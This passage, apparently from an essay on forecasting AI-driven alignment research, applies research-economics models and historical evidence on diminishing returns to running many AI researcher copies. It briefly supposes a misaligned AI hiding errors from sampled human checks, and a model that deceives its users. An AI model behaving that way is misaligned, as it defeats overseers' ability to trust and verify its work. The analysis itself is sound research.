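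But copies and experiments compete for those chips, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for running AI researchers and computing power for experiments as separate inputs. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with γ at 0.4, a laboratory that can use its chips for either purpose does best to reserve 40 percent of them for experiments. A laboratory with a thousand times as many chips could then expand both uses a thousandfold, and F would rise a thousandfold for any σ. Added copies contribute less mainly when the computing power for experiments does not grow with them.

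### Work that only people can do

Some research tasks may stay with people. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In alignment, tasks may also stay with people because they do not yet trust AI systems to check each other's work, even if the systems are able to.

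Suppose human checking makes up 5 percent of the work and copies do the other 95 percent instantly. If all the human researchers move to checking, they get through it 20 times as fast as before, so the whole project can go at most 20 times as fast, no matter how many more copies are added. The gain would be smaller if some of the researchers kept doing their previous work.

The figure of 20 assumes that the project needs a fixed amount of checking for every unit of other work. Tadepalli's model relaxes this assumption by letting extra output on some tasks partly make up for a shortage on others. If people must do a share h of the tasks, the most that total research output can rise is

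(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. With h at 5 percent, the limit is 20 if σ is 0, 400 if σ is 0.5, and about 2,200 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. After allowing for crowding with λ at 0.6, a 2,200-fold rise in output speeds up progress about 100-fold.

The low figure seems more accurate for checking results. Running more experiments can make up for a shortage of good hypotheses, but more results don't help much if nobody knows which ones to believe. People could check only a sample, which would be reasonable for ordinary mistakes but riskier if a misaligned system were hiding its errors in the rest.

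Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar mathematics to research in general, assuming that tasks are hard to substitute for one another (σ = 0.5) and that machines start with a third of research spending. In his model, infinitely capable AI that did 90 percent of what human researchers now do would speed up progress by a factor of at most 225. If it did 25 percent, the limit would be a factor of 4. Jones expects the largest gains where thinking makes up nearly all the work, as in pure mathematics, and smaller ones in experimental fields such as drug development. Alignment research includes both theoretical and experimental work.

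Economists who expect AI to transform growth do not dispute that such limits exist. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) emphasizes how much the tasks still left to people limit growth until then. The second point is more relevant under a capability cap, because AI systems that aren't improving can't learn the remaining tasks. People could still hand over more work if they came to trust the existing systems.

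### Costs that come with people

Human newcomers need years of education and then training from experienced researchers. If each newcomer takes up a fifth of an experienced researcher's week, training 3,000 of them at once would take 600 experienced researchers away from their own research full-time. Trammell notes that a new AI copy can start with the same weights and working context as one that is already productive. Copies may also avoid some of the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that each generation of scientists has to learn before contributing anything new.

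The time spent on communication grows faster than headcount, since ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000. Suppose that keeping up with each colleague takes 0.1 percent of a researcher's time. A group of 500 would then spend half its time keeping up and do as much research as 250 people who didn't have to. A group of 1,000 would have almost no time for research. Real fields avoid this by splitting into specialties and reading selectively, but they duplicate more work as a result. AI copies can exchange code and full experiment logs, so they should need less time to keep up with each other. If they needed a tenth as much time per colleague, a thousand copies would lose only 10 percent of their time, but ten thousand would have almost none left for research.

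Growing fields may also have to accept weaker recruits, if the most suitable people join first. Suppose that each time a field doubles, its newest member is 20 percent less productive. A thousandfold expansion from 600 people would multiply the field's output by only about 110, even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work. This problem doesn't apply to copies of an AI model, because the thousandth is as able as the first. Copies also won't leave to start a competing company, which Trammell counts as another advantage of AI researchers.

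### Shared mistakes

Copies need no training because they are identical, but for the same reason they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses one flaw in five. Five human reviewers who make mistakes independently would all miss the same flaw only about once in 3,000. Five copies that miss exactly the same flaws would still miss one in five, so the last four reviews would add nothing. Even if every copy shares only half of its missed flaws with all the others, one flaw in ten would survive any number of reviews. Human reviewers also share some blind spots, especially if they trained in the same place, so in practice they would miss more than one flaw in 3,000.

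The same problem limits the search for ideas. If there is a 50 percent chance that the solution lies in a blind spot common to all the copies, adding more copies can't raise the chance of success above 50 percent. Using models from several developers would help to the extent that their blind spots differ. Where it doesn't help, people have to do more of the checking, which makes the 20-fold limit harder to avoid.

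So an exponent estimated from human science is too low for AI copies to the extent that it reflects training and weaker recruits, but too high to the extent that the human field had a variety of minds, or equipment that grew along with the staff. The table gives my rough judgment of each cause when a workforce grows a thousandfold.

| Cause | Force for people | Force for AI copies |
|---|---|---|
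| Serial thinking | Strong | Weaker if copies think faster than people |
| Serial experiments | Strong | Strong until chips or methods get faster |
| Duplication | Moderate, and worse between rivals | Weak with assigned directions, strong if the pool of ideas is narrow |
| Search for the best idea | Depends on the tail; limits quality more than speed | The same, but worse if copies' ideas are too alike |
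| Computing power | Moderate if budgets grow with staff | Strong if only the number of copies grows |
| Human checking | Weak, because new researchers can also check | Possibly the tightest limit: 20-fold if it is 5 percent of the work |
| Training | Strong when a field grows fast | Almost none |
| Communication | Strong in large groups | Weaker, but still grows with numbers |
| Weaker recruits | Moderate to strong | None among identical copies |
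| Shared mistakes | Weak to moderate | Strong for copies of one model |

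## Long-run records of research effort and progress

Economists have measured diminishing returns by comparing research effort with progress over several decades. The best-known comparison is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). In almost every case in the paper, research effort rose steeply while progress continued at the same pace or slowed, so each researcher achieved less. Output per researcher can fall because of crowding (λ) or depletion (β). Only crowding affects how much sooner a thousandfold workforce would reach a fixed goal, so the fall alone doesn't show that adding researchers does little good.

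### Measuring effort and output

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually estimates the number of researchers by dividing company and government spending on the relevant research by the average income of men with at least four years of college. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, which is how many people the budget could have hired. Because budgets also pay for equipment and materials, the measure counts that spending as extra staff. It also partly adjusts for talent, since weaker recruits earn less and so add less to the total.

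The cases appear in detail in the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), and a few figures changed slightly before publication.

### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues treat this pace as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over that period, the effective number of researchers at chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. By 2014, the same doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Other ways of adding up the industry's research give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

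American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seeds grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yield growth slowed, so output per researcher fell 52-fold. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, effort rose only fivefold and output per researcher fell 12-fold. For cotton, output per researcher fell fourfold when only seed research is counted, but rose by about two thirds when crop protection is included.

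In medicine, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend, although drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Output per researcher fell 11-fold from 1970 to 2007, then partly recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. For individual diseases, Bloom and colleagues measure output by the years of life saved by falling death rates, and effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006.

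In cancer research, output per trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields become easier to find at first. That could be true of alignment, a young field still building its basic tools.

These cases might be unusual, so they also looked at publicly traded American companies, using sales growth as a measure of new ideas. Among 469 companies with data spanning three decades, research effort rose nearly fourfold and output per researcher fell ninefold. Only 12 percent of the companies became more productive. Sales are a crude measure, because companies grow and shrink for many reasons besides research. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a company's sales fell. When those decades are included, with any growth below 1 percent a year counted as 1 percent, output per researcher still falls eightfold.

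Research effort across the whole American economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell somewhat. Productivity growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in output per researcher | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
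| Transistors per chip | 1971 to 2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969 to 2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969 to 2009 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 3.7 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968 to 2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | no comparable unit |
| Company sales | three decades from 1980 | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

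Chips have the smallest β in the table. With β at 0.2, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate that a fixed workforce can achieve by 13 percent, compared with about 90 percent when β is 3.4. Output per chip researcher still fell 18-fold, because the industry expanded its research so fast and chip density doubled more than 20 times. Crop yields doubled only about once in that period.

### Why the decline does not reveal λ

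In Jones's formula, output per researcher is the growth rate divided by I, which equals

θ A^(−β) I^(λ−1)

This falls as technology advances if β is above 0, and as the workforce grows if λ is below 1. In nearly all of these cases, technology advanced and the workforce grew at the same time.

The chip industry shows how little we can then learn about λ from the record. Its research effort grew by about 6.8 percent a year and chip density by 35 percent a year. For growth to stay steady, λ times 6.8 must equal β times 35, so β must be about a fifth of λ. This holds for λ = 1 and β = 0.19, for λ = 0.2 and β = 0.04, and for λ = 0 and β = 0. In the last case, chip density would have grown at the same rate whatever the number of researchers. If the industry had suddenly multiplied its researchers by a thousand, its pace would have risen a thousandfold in the first case, fourfold in the second and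 not at all in the third.

Bloom and colleagues explicitly set λ to 1. They wanted to know whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, and they point out that a moderately lower λ would shrink the measured decline but not remove it. Even halving the growth rate of effort, which they call an extreme adjustment, would leave a substantial decline. They also note that economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and that one considered a value above 1 because researchers can help one another. These are good reasons for economists studying long-run growth to leave λ aside, but a laboratory deciding how many copies to run has to consider it.

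### What counts as steady progress

The measured decline also depends on what counts as one unit of progress. Soon after the working paper appeared, the economist Brad DeLong briefly asked in *Should-Read* (2017) why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues worked out how much the choice of benchmark matters in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*.

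If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, then each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014. The yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times larger in 2014, and there were 18 times as many researchers.

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently, as percentage growth for chips and crops but as years of life for medicine. If each further year of life takes more ideas than the last, so that life expectancy rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical researchers became slightly more productive between 1975 and 2006. Guzey and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues based the medical unit on the historical trend, which makes output look steady. If output is steady by definition, any increase in the number of researchers will look like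 a fall in their productivity. For crops, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues kept counting percentage growth even though yields had risen in a roughly straight line.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They call their definition of an idea convenient and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They defend the change of unit for medicine on the grounds that life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade, while incomes grew by a steady percentage. Percentage growth is also a sensible measure for chips, since a thousand extra transistors would have transformed an early chip but make no difference to a modern one. The finding that 18 times as many researchers did not push chip density above its historical trend is still informative, whatever the unit.

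Alignment would be harder still to measure. Suppose that every year a team halves the rate at which a model deceives its users, from 8 percent to 4, then 2, then 1. The yearly gain shrinks from four percentage points to one, which makes the team seem to be running out of ideas, but its progress is steady if we count halvings. Both descriptions are accurate, though a developer who can tolerate only one deception in a million interactions would probably prefer to count halvings.

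The choice of unit changes β and r but not λ. The critics have therefore weakened the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but they have not shown that adding researchers works any better or worse.

### Weaker recruits and better equipment

As research expands, it may draw in people who are less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labor force in research tripled. They can't observe ability, so they infer it from pay. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession were less able than the average researcher. Pay among researchers also became more unequal, as expected if the profession had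 added people of lower ability. Most of the estimated decline in ability comes from the expansion of college education.

In the 2026 appendix to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors by the decade of their first patent. After adjusting for the year of each patent, they find that inventors who started in the 2010s received over 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They caution that this could partly reflect differences in experience. Scientists and engineers in a later generation also scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in an earlier one, while other workers' scores did not shift in the same way.

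Dividing research budgets by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, should give weaker recruits less weight, but it may not fully correct for falling ability. The wage they use is the average for college graduates. If graduates became less able on average, that wage rose more slowly than pay for a given level of ability, and dividing by it exaggerates the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues recognized this problem and got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead. Even so, their count of effective researchers has grown since 1960 much as Ekerdt and Wu's plain headcount has. A full correction for a halving of ability should have made their count grow more slowly, unless rising spending on equipment hid the difference.

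If average ability did halve and the wage adjustment missed it, weaker recruits would explain a factor of two in the eightfold fall in output per researcher that Bloom and colleagues found between the 1960s and the 2000s. The remaining fourfold fall would need another explanation. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting for the decline in ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which is equivalent to raising r by the same factor. A laboratory that added identical copies of an AI researcher would avoid the part of the decline caused by weaker recruits.

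By contrast, AI copies competing for a fixed supply of chips would probably do worse than the historical record suggests, if research depends on equipment as much as *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* finds. The paper attributes at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to research inputs other than labor, and those inputs grew much faster than the workforce. It also finds that labor and equipment work best in combination.

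### Counting patents instead of growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge the decline itself in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and many other factors. Fort and colleagues instead count patents, using records of all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

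Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017 but fell among publicly traded companies. Those companies' share of patents also fell, from 63 to 55 percent, so a sample limited to them misses a growing part of American invention. Even among publicly traded companies, the number of highly cited and breakthrough patents rose relative to research spending.

Fort and colleagues also estimate how a firm's patents respond when it changes its own research budget. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent larger budget went with about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s with about 4.8 percent more. These elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48 resemble λ, although they relate patents to money instead of to researchers. If they held for enormous increases, a thousandfold larger budget would multiply a firm's patents by about 6 with an elasticity of 0.26 and by about 28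 with an elasticity of 0.48.

The estimates are not causal, since a firm may raise its budget because it already has promising ideas. They also describe one firm expanding by itself. If every firm in a field expanded at once, more of them would make the same inventions, which could lower the exponent for the field. But firms can also learn from one another's discoveries, which would raise it.

Fort and colleagues find that the link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker held steady or strengthened. This is evidence against another possibility, that firms started to patent smaller ideas, which should have weakened the link. Growth not explained by patents declined. These results fit a world in which research still works but other influences hold the economy back, though Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could still be getting scarcer.

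Economy-wide productivity is therefore a poor guide to how alignment research would respond to extra workers. Patents reflect researchers' work more directly, and patent-based estimates still imply strongly diminishing returns within a firm.

### Estimates of λ itself

Other economists have estimated λ directly. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many of these published estimates in a meta-regression, which looks for features of the studies that go with higher or lower values. The average estimate is about 0.2. At that value, doubling the resources for research would produce only about 15 percent more new knowledge per year, and increasing them a thousandfold would produce about four times as much.

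The pooled studies relate the production of new knowledge to research resources and existing knowledge. Erdil and colleagues note that economists in this literature typically measure new knowledge by patents or productivity, and resources by research spending or the number of full-time researchers. Some samples are groups of countries. A value of 0.2 therefore describes how national or industrial output varies with research effort, which differs from what happens when one laboratory puts more researchers on one problem.

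Sequeira and Neves found signs of publication bias. If journals prefer studies that find a clear effect of research resources, the published average of 0.2 will be too high. But estimates of λ are higher in studies that measure effort by labor, which is closer to the question about AI copies. They are also higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a method that isolates the changes in research effort that have an outside cause. This method can correct for errors in measuring effort, which tend to lower estimates of λ because miscounting researchers makes progress look less responsive to their number. A value somewhat above 0.2 therefore seems more plausible for labor, though the average gives little support for a value near 1.

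Erdil and colleagues show that λ is hard to estimate even from good records. They used the same American data on productivity and researchers from 1948 to 2014 that Bloom and colleagues used, and let λ and β vary freely. Their best fit has λ at 1.33, but the standard error is 0.82, so the data are also compatible with values well above 2. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ is 0, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

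That result doesn't mean that researchers are useless, because productivity and the research workforce rose together so closely (with a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data are only about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent years would be. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the research workforce raised American productivity must have other reasons for believing it. They think a similar criticism applies to the other cases that Bloom and colleagues studied.

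The evidence from computer chess is clearer. Erdil and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2024 on Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers continually improve. They measured progress by how much less computing power a newer version needs to play as well as an older one, and effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where contributors try out proposed changes. Because testing did not rise in step with the program's efficiency, they could estimate the two exponents separately. They found a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and a β of 0.48.

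If the estimate held at that scale, a thousand times as many tests would speed up progress about 15-fold. Values two standard errors lower and higher would give 5-fold and 45-fold speedups.

Chess is a useful comparison for alignment problems whose solutions can be scored, since a computer can test each proposal by playing games. But the estimate concerns the number of tests rather than the number of people. A contributor can run more tests without having more ideas, and extra people might choose better ideas to test. Contributors may also run more tests when they expect good results. The evidence that the number of tests affects progress is also modest. Erdil and colleagues fitted models to the first four fifths of the record and checked them on the rest, where a model that ignored the number of tests predicted progress only slightly worse.

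Estimating r by simply dividing one growth rate by the other can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, which would give an r of 2.4, but the full estimate from the same data is about 0.8.

### AI research

The records for AI research are shorter. Erdil and colleagues studied computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured progress by how quickly the computing power or experience needed to reach a given performance fell. They measured effort by the number of people publishing in each field. But they had only one average rate of progress for each field, so they had to start with a broad guess about the exponents and see how far the data narrowed it.

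The data narrowed the range for λ very little. The middle estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.29 to 6.0. At the bottom of that range, a workforce a thousand times larger would speed up progress sevenfold. At the top, it would speed up progress by a factor of a billion billion, which is implausible. The range for reinforcement learning is about as wide. The middle values therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that AI researchers don't crowd one another.

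The data constrain r, the ratio of λ to β, better than they constrain λ or β separately. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 1.4 for computer vision and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Forecasters care about r because, in simple models, a value above 1 means that AI systems improving their own software could make progress faster and faster. Under a capability cap that feedback stops, and r alone isn't enough to work out how much extra copies would help. For example, r is 1.5 if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and also if λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, but a workforce a thousand times larger would work 8 times as fast in the first case and 500 times as fast in the second.

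Estimates of r also usually leave out computing power. Whitfill and Wu reached their two opposite answers about whether labor can replace it by studying spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company will buy much more of whichever input becomes relatively cheap if the two are good substitutes, but will keep them in nearly fixed proportions, whatever they cost, if they are poor substitutes.

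Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.6, which means computing and labor replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew, and a single experiment near the frontier became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity is about −0.1. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which labor can't replace experiments at all.

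A laboratory might increase its labor a thousandfold by adding copies, without adding computing power for experiments. With γ at 0.4, as in the earlier examples, and an elasticity of 2.6, its effective research effort would rise about 440-fold before any loss from crowding. With an elasticity of 0, its effort wouldn't rise at all.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. For research computing power, they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption, as they point out, holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate near 0 could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also weak,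 because if the simpler version had been right, taking account of model size shouldn't have changed the estimate so much.

The companies also spent most of this money on making models more capable. The higher elasticity may be more accurate for alignment researchers who can learn what they need from small models, because they would depend less on frontier experiments. Forecasters have not resolved the question either. Tadepalli leaves experimental computing power out of a 2026 model of automated research but acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck.

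### Slow growth and uncertain boundaries

Research effort grew slowly in nearly all of these records. A thousandfold increase would take about a century at the chip industry's growth rate of 6.8 percent a year, and about 160 years at the 4.3 percent that Bloom and colleagues report for the whole American economy. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and shortages of talent to be worse when a country tries to double its research within a year than when it expands gradually. Copies of an AI researcher would avoid the shortage of talent but not the duplication. Slow-growing fields offer little evidence of how bad the duplication would be, so cases in which the number of researchers changed suddenly are more informative.

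It is also unclear whose work to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but gave up because they could not say which research to count, since electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper. In the chip industry, Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of research spending in 1971. Counting Intel alone would lead to the conclusion that output per researcher had fallen 347-fold, rather than the 18-fold found for the whole industry.

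Erdil and colleagues warn that this problem is worst in new fields, where a narrow count starts from almost nothing and so grows much faster than a broad one. For example, when the compiler of the tally of technical AI safety researchers corrected the 2016 figure upward, the workforce's estimated growth up to 2025 fell from about twelvefold to about sixfold.

Suppose the pace of alignment research tripled over those years, which nobody has measured, and depletion was negligible. The old count then implies a λ of 0.44 and the corrected count a λ of 0.61. If useful work also came from a wider group of machine learning researchers, and that group only doubled, λ would be 1.6. A workforce a thousand times larger would speed up research 21-fold on the old count, 69-fold on the corrected count, and more than 50,000-fold on the count that includes the wider group.

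## Natural experiments with researcher numbers and funding

Sometimes a field gains or loses researchers for reasons unrelated to its progress, such as when a state collapses or a government expels its scientists. These natural experiments are better evidence on the parallel-labor exponent λ than decades of slow growth. In Jones's formula, a sudden arrival of researchers raises I while A barely changes, so depletion has almost no effect. If headcount jumps by 20 percent and the pace of progress rises by 8 percent, λ is log 1.08 divided by log 1.20, or about 0.42, regardless of β.

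Promising fields attract people and money, so a field may grow and progress quickly for the same reason, and λ will then look too high. When an event outside science changes a field's researcher numbers or funding, economists can reduce this bias by comparing the field with similar ones that the event didn't affect. The comparison captures the short-run response, before universities and funders have adapted. This makes it relevant to AI copies, which could arrive within months.

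### Soviet mathematicians in America

Soviet mathematicians worked for decades in near isolation from the West and specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how much the earlier work of about 29,000 American mathematicians overlapped with Soviet specialties. They then compared mathematicians with high and low overlap before and after 1992.

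The émigrés added only about 1 percent to the headcount, but they were unusually productive, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. In the ten most Soviet-style fields, the émigrés' papers equaled about 12 percent of what other established mathematicians in the country published, compared with less than 4 percent in the ten most American-style fields.

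Output fell among American mathematicians whose specialties matched those of the Soviets. A mathematician whose specialties correlated perfectly with the Soviets' lost 0.13 papers a year relative to one with no correlation, or 2.2 papers over the whole period. Borjas and Doran describe this as a fall of about a third, since the average American published 6.8 papers. But hardly anyone had a perfect overlap. Among thesis advisers the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of only 0.2 papers, or 3 percent.

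To see what happened to mathematics as a whole, Borjas and Doran predicted how much the Americans would have published from 1992 to 1999 if their careers had followed the earlier pattern.

| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
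| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

These totals give a rough estimate of λ if we use the émigrés' own papers to measure the labor they added. Their papers added 3.9 percent, and total output was 2.5 percent below the prediction, so λ would be about −0.6. Under a second prediction, which uses a different method and runs to 2008, their papers added 5.7 percent and total output was 3.8 percent above the prediction, so λ would be about 0.7. Neither total differs significantly from its prediction. The second estimate of λ ranges from about −0.1 to 1.4 within two standard errors.

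Borjas and Doran correctly conclude that there is no evidence of a large increase in the size of the "mathematics pie", but an influx this small could not have produced one even if λ were 1. Their finding that established researchers with similar interests lost ground is much firmer than any conclusion about λ drawn from the totals.

The losses are also too large to attribute easily to the émigrés alone. American output fell 607 papers a year short of the prediction, or 1.6 for every paper an émigré published. Some of the rest may be due to the more than 11,000 Soviet mathematicians who stayed home but could now compete for space in Western journals. If so, counting only the arrivals understates the shock.

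### Testing the explanation from fixed posts and pages

Borjas and Doran attribute the crowding out mainly to limits on jobs and funding that did not ease when the émigrés came. The number of full-time faculty in American doctorate-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990 and 1994, and it fell at the 82 leading institutions. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused. Displaced Americans moved to weaker institutions with more teaching, or left for jobs on Wall Street.

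The pattern of losses fits this account. Early-career mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to move if their university later hired an émigré, while older ones, most of whom presumably had tenure, were no more likely to move than before.

Comparisons between countries give weaker support. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, mathematicians with Soviet-style research interests lost more where more émigrés arrived and where mathematicians relied more on internationally shared journals. Together these two factors account for about 80 percent of the variation between the ten countries. But ten countries is a very small sample, and across all 26 countries in the data the two factors account for between 17 and 37 percent.

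Some countries fit the pattern badly. India received eight émigrés and China none, and the two had the same score for reliance on shared journals. Yet mathematicians with Soviet-style interests lost nearly as much output in India as in the United States, while in China their output rose, if it changed at all. Israel took in émigrés equal to 12 percent of its mathematicians, but the estimated loss there was smaller than the American one and could be zero. Fixed posts probably explain part of the American loss, but the explanation does not hold generally.

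A count of papers can also miss extra research because journal space is limited. If journals print the same number of papers each year, extra mathematicians can raise the standard of those papers but not their number, however many theorems they prove. Citations to American and émigré work together were 3.7 percent above the prediction, a difference that was again not significant. Borjas and Doran also found that the Americans with the most overlap wrote fewer top papers. But they defined a top paper as one above a fixed percentile of all papers published that year, so each émigré paper that qualified displaced someone else's.

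### Émigré chemists and American patents

An earlier migration seems to have had the opposite effect. The Nazi government dismissed 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, most of them because they were Jewish, and 26 of the 93 later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) covers 166 classes of American patents in which German academic chemists had been active, and compares the 60 that included an émigré's patent with the other 106. The count excludes the émigrés' own patents.

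After 1933, patents by American inventors rose from 149 to 287 a year per class in the émigrés' classes, and from 218 to 249 in the others. With adjustments for the age of each class, foreign patenting and patent-sharing agreements between companies, the émigrés' classes gained 75 patents a year, or 31 percent. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and colleagues also predicted the émigrés' classes from what dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning careers in America. This method gives an increase of 71 percent.

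An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to 4,500 a year (counting a patent once for each class it belongs to), while the émigrés themselves obtained about ten a year at their peak. The 26 professors probably didn't cause the whole increase. The gap was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, so other causes had a long time to contribute. When Moser and colleagues allow each class to follow its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates are no longer statistically significant. The estimates may also include the effects of other émigrés, since at least 34 younger chemists made the same journey. The evidence that the professors increased patenting therefore seems more reliable than the estimates of how much.

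The two studies have similar findings on established researchers. American inventors who had held patents before 1933 gained nothing from the émigrés' arrival, and those with more of their patents in the émigrés' classes became slightly less likely to patent again. The growth came from newcomers, with about 58 more researchers entering each émigré class every year, an increase of 35 percent. Three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes.

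So the results differ mostly because chemistry could take in more people. The patent office has no quota for inventions, whereas American universities had an almost fixed number of posts in mathematics. The studies also count different people. Borjas and Doran's totals include only mathematicians active before 1990, so they would miss a wave of newcomers like the one in chemistry, though there is little sign that mathematics had one. Unemployment among new American doctorates in mathematics reached 12 percent in 1991. Students of Soviet émigrés published more, but only 3 percent of students had such an adviser. Students of Americans with research interests like the Soviets' published less, and on balance the average student was probably slightly worse off.

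In chemistry, entrants rose by 35 percent and patents by 31 percent, which would put λ at about 0.9. But this estimate is nearly worthless, because a researcher counts as an entrant only on obtaining a patent, so the two numbers have to rise and fall together.

### The matching limit for AI copies

AI copies don't need tenured posts, and a displaced copy doesn't leave research and lose its skills, because a laboratory can stop it and restart it later. The closest equivalent to a fixed number of posts is a fixed supply of chips for experiments, though a laboratory can add chips more easily than universities could add posts in the 1990s.

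Borjas and Doran suggest that scarce attention may limit a field more fundamentally than scarce jobs or journal space. A result becomes part of a field only when leading researchers absorb it. Suppose the people responsible for a laboratory's alignment decisions can absorb 100 results a month, and its copies already produce 100. If the laboratory tripled the number of copies, these people would still absorb only 100 results a month. The laboratory could pick the best 100 of 300, but for conceptual work the same people would have to read all 300 to choose them.

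Another reason the chemists are a poor guide to copies of an AI model is that they brought knowledge American inventors lacked. Historians report that American universities were more willing to accept émigrés in fields where the country was weak. The Soviet mathematicians also brought new ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a visitor from the Soviet Union helped. Extra copies of a model add no knowledge that the first copy lacked, though a model from another developer might.

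### Dismissals from German universities

If researchers get in one another's way, those who remain should produce more when some leave. Suppose a field loses 17 percent of its researchers, as German and Austrian academic chemistry did. Each remaining researcher's output should rise by about 10 percent if λ is 0.5, or about 17 percent if λ is 0.2. If researchers mainly help one another, the output of those who remain should fall.

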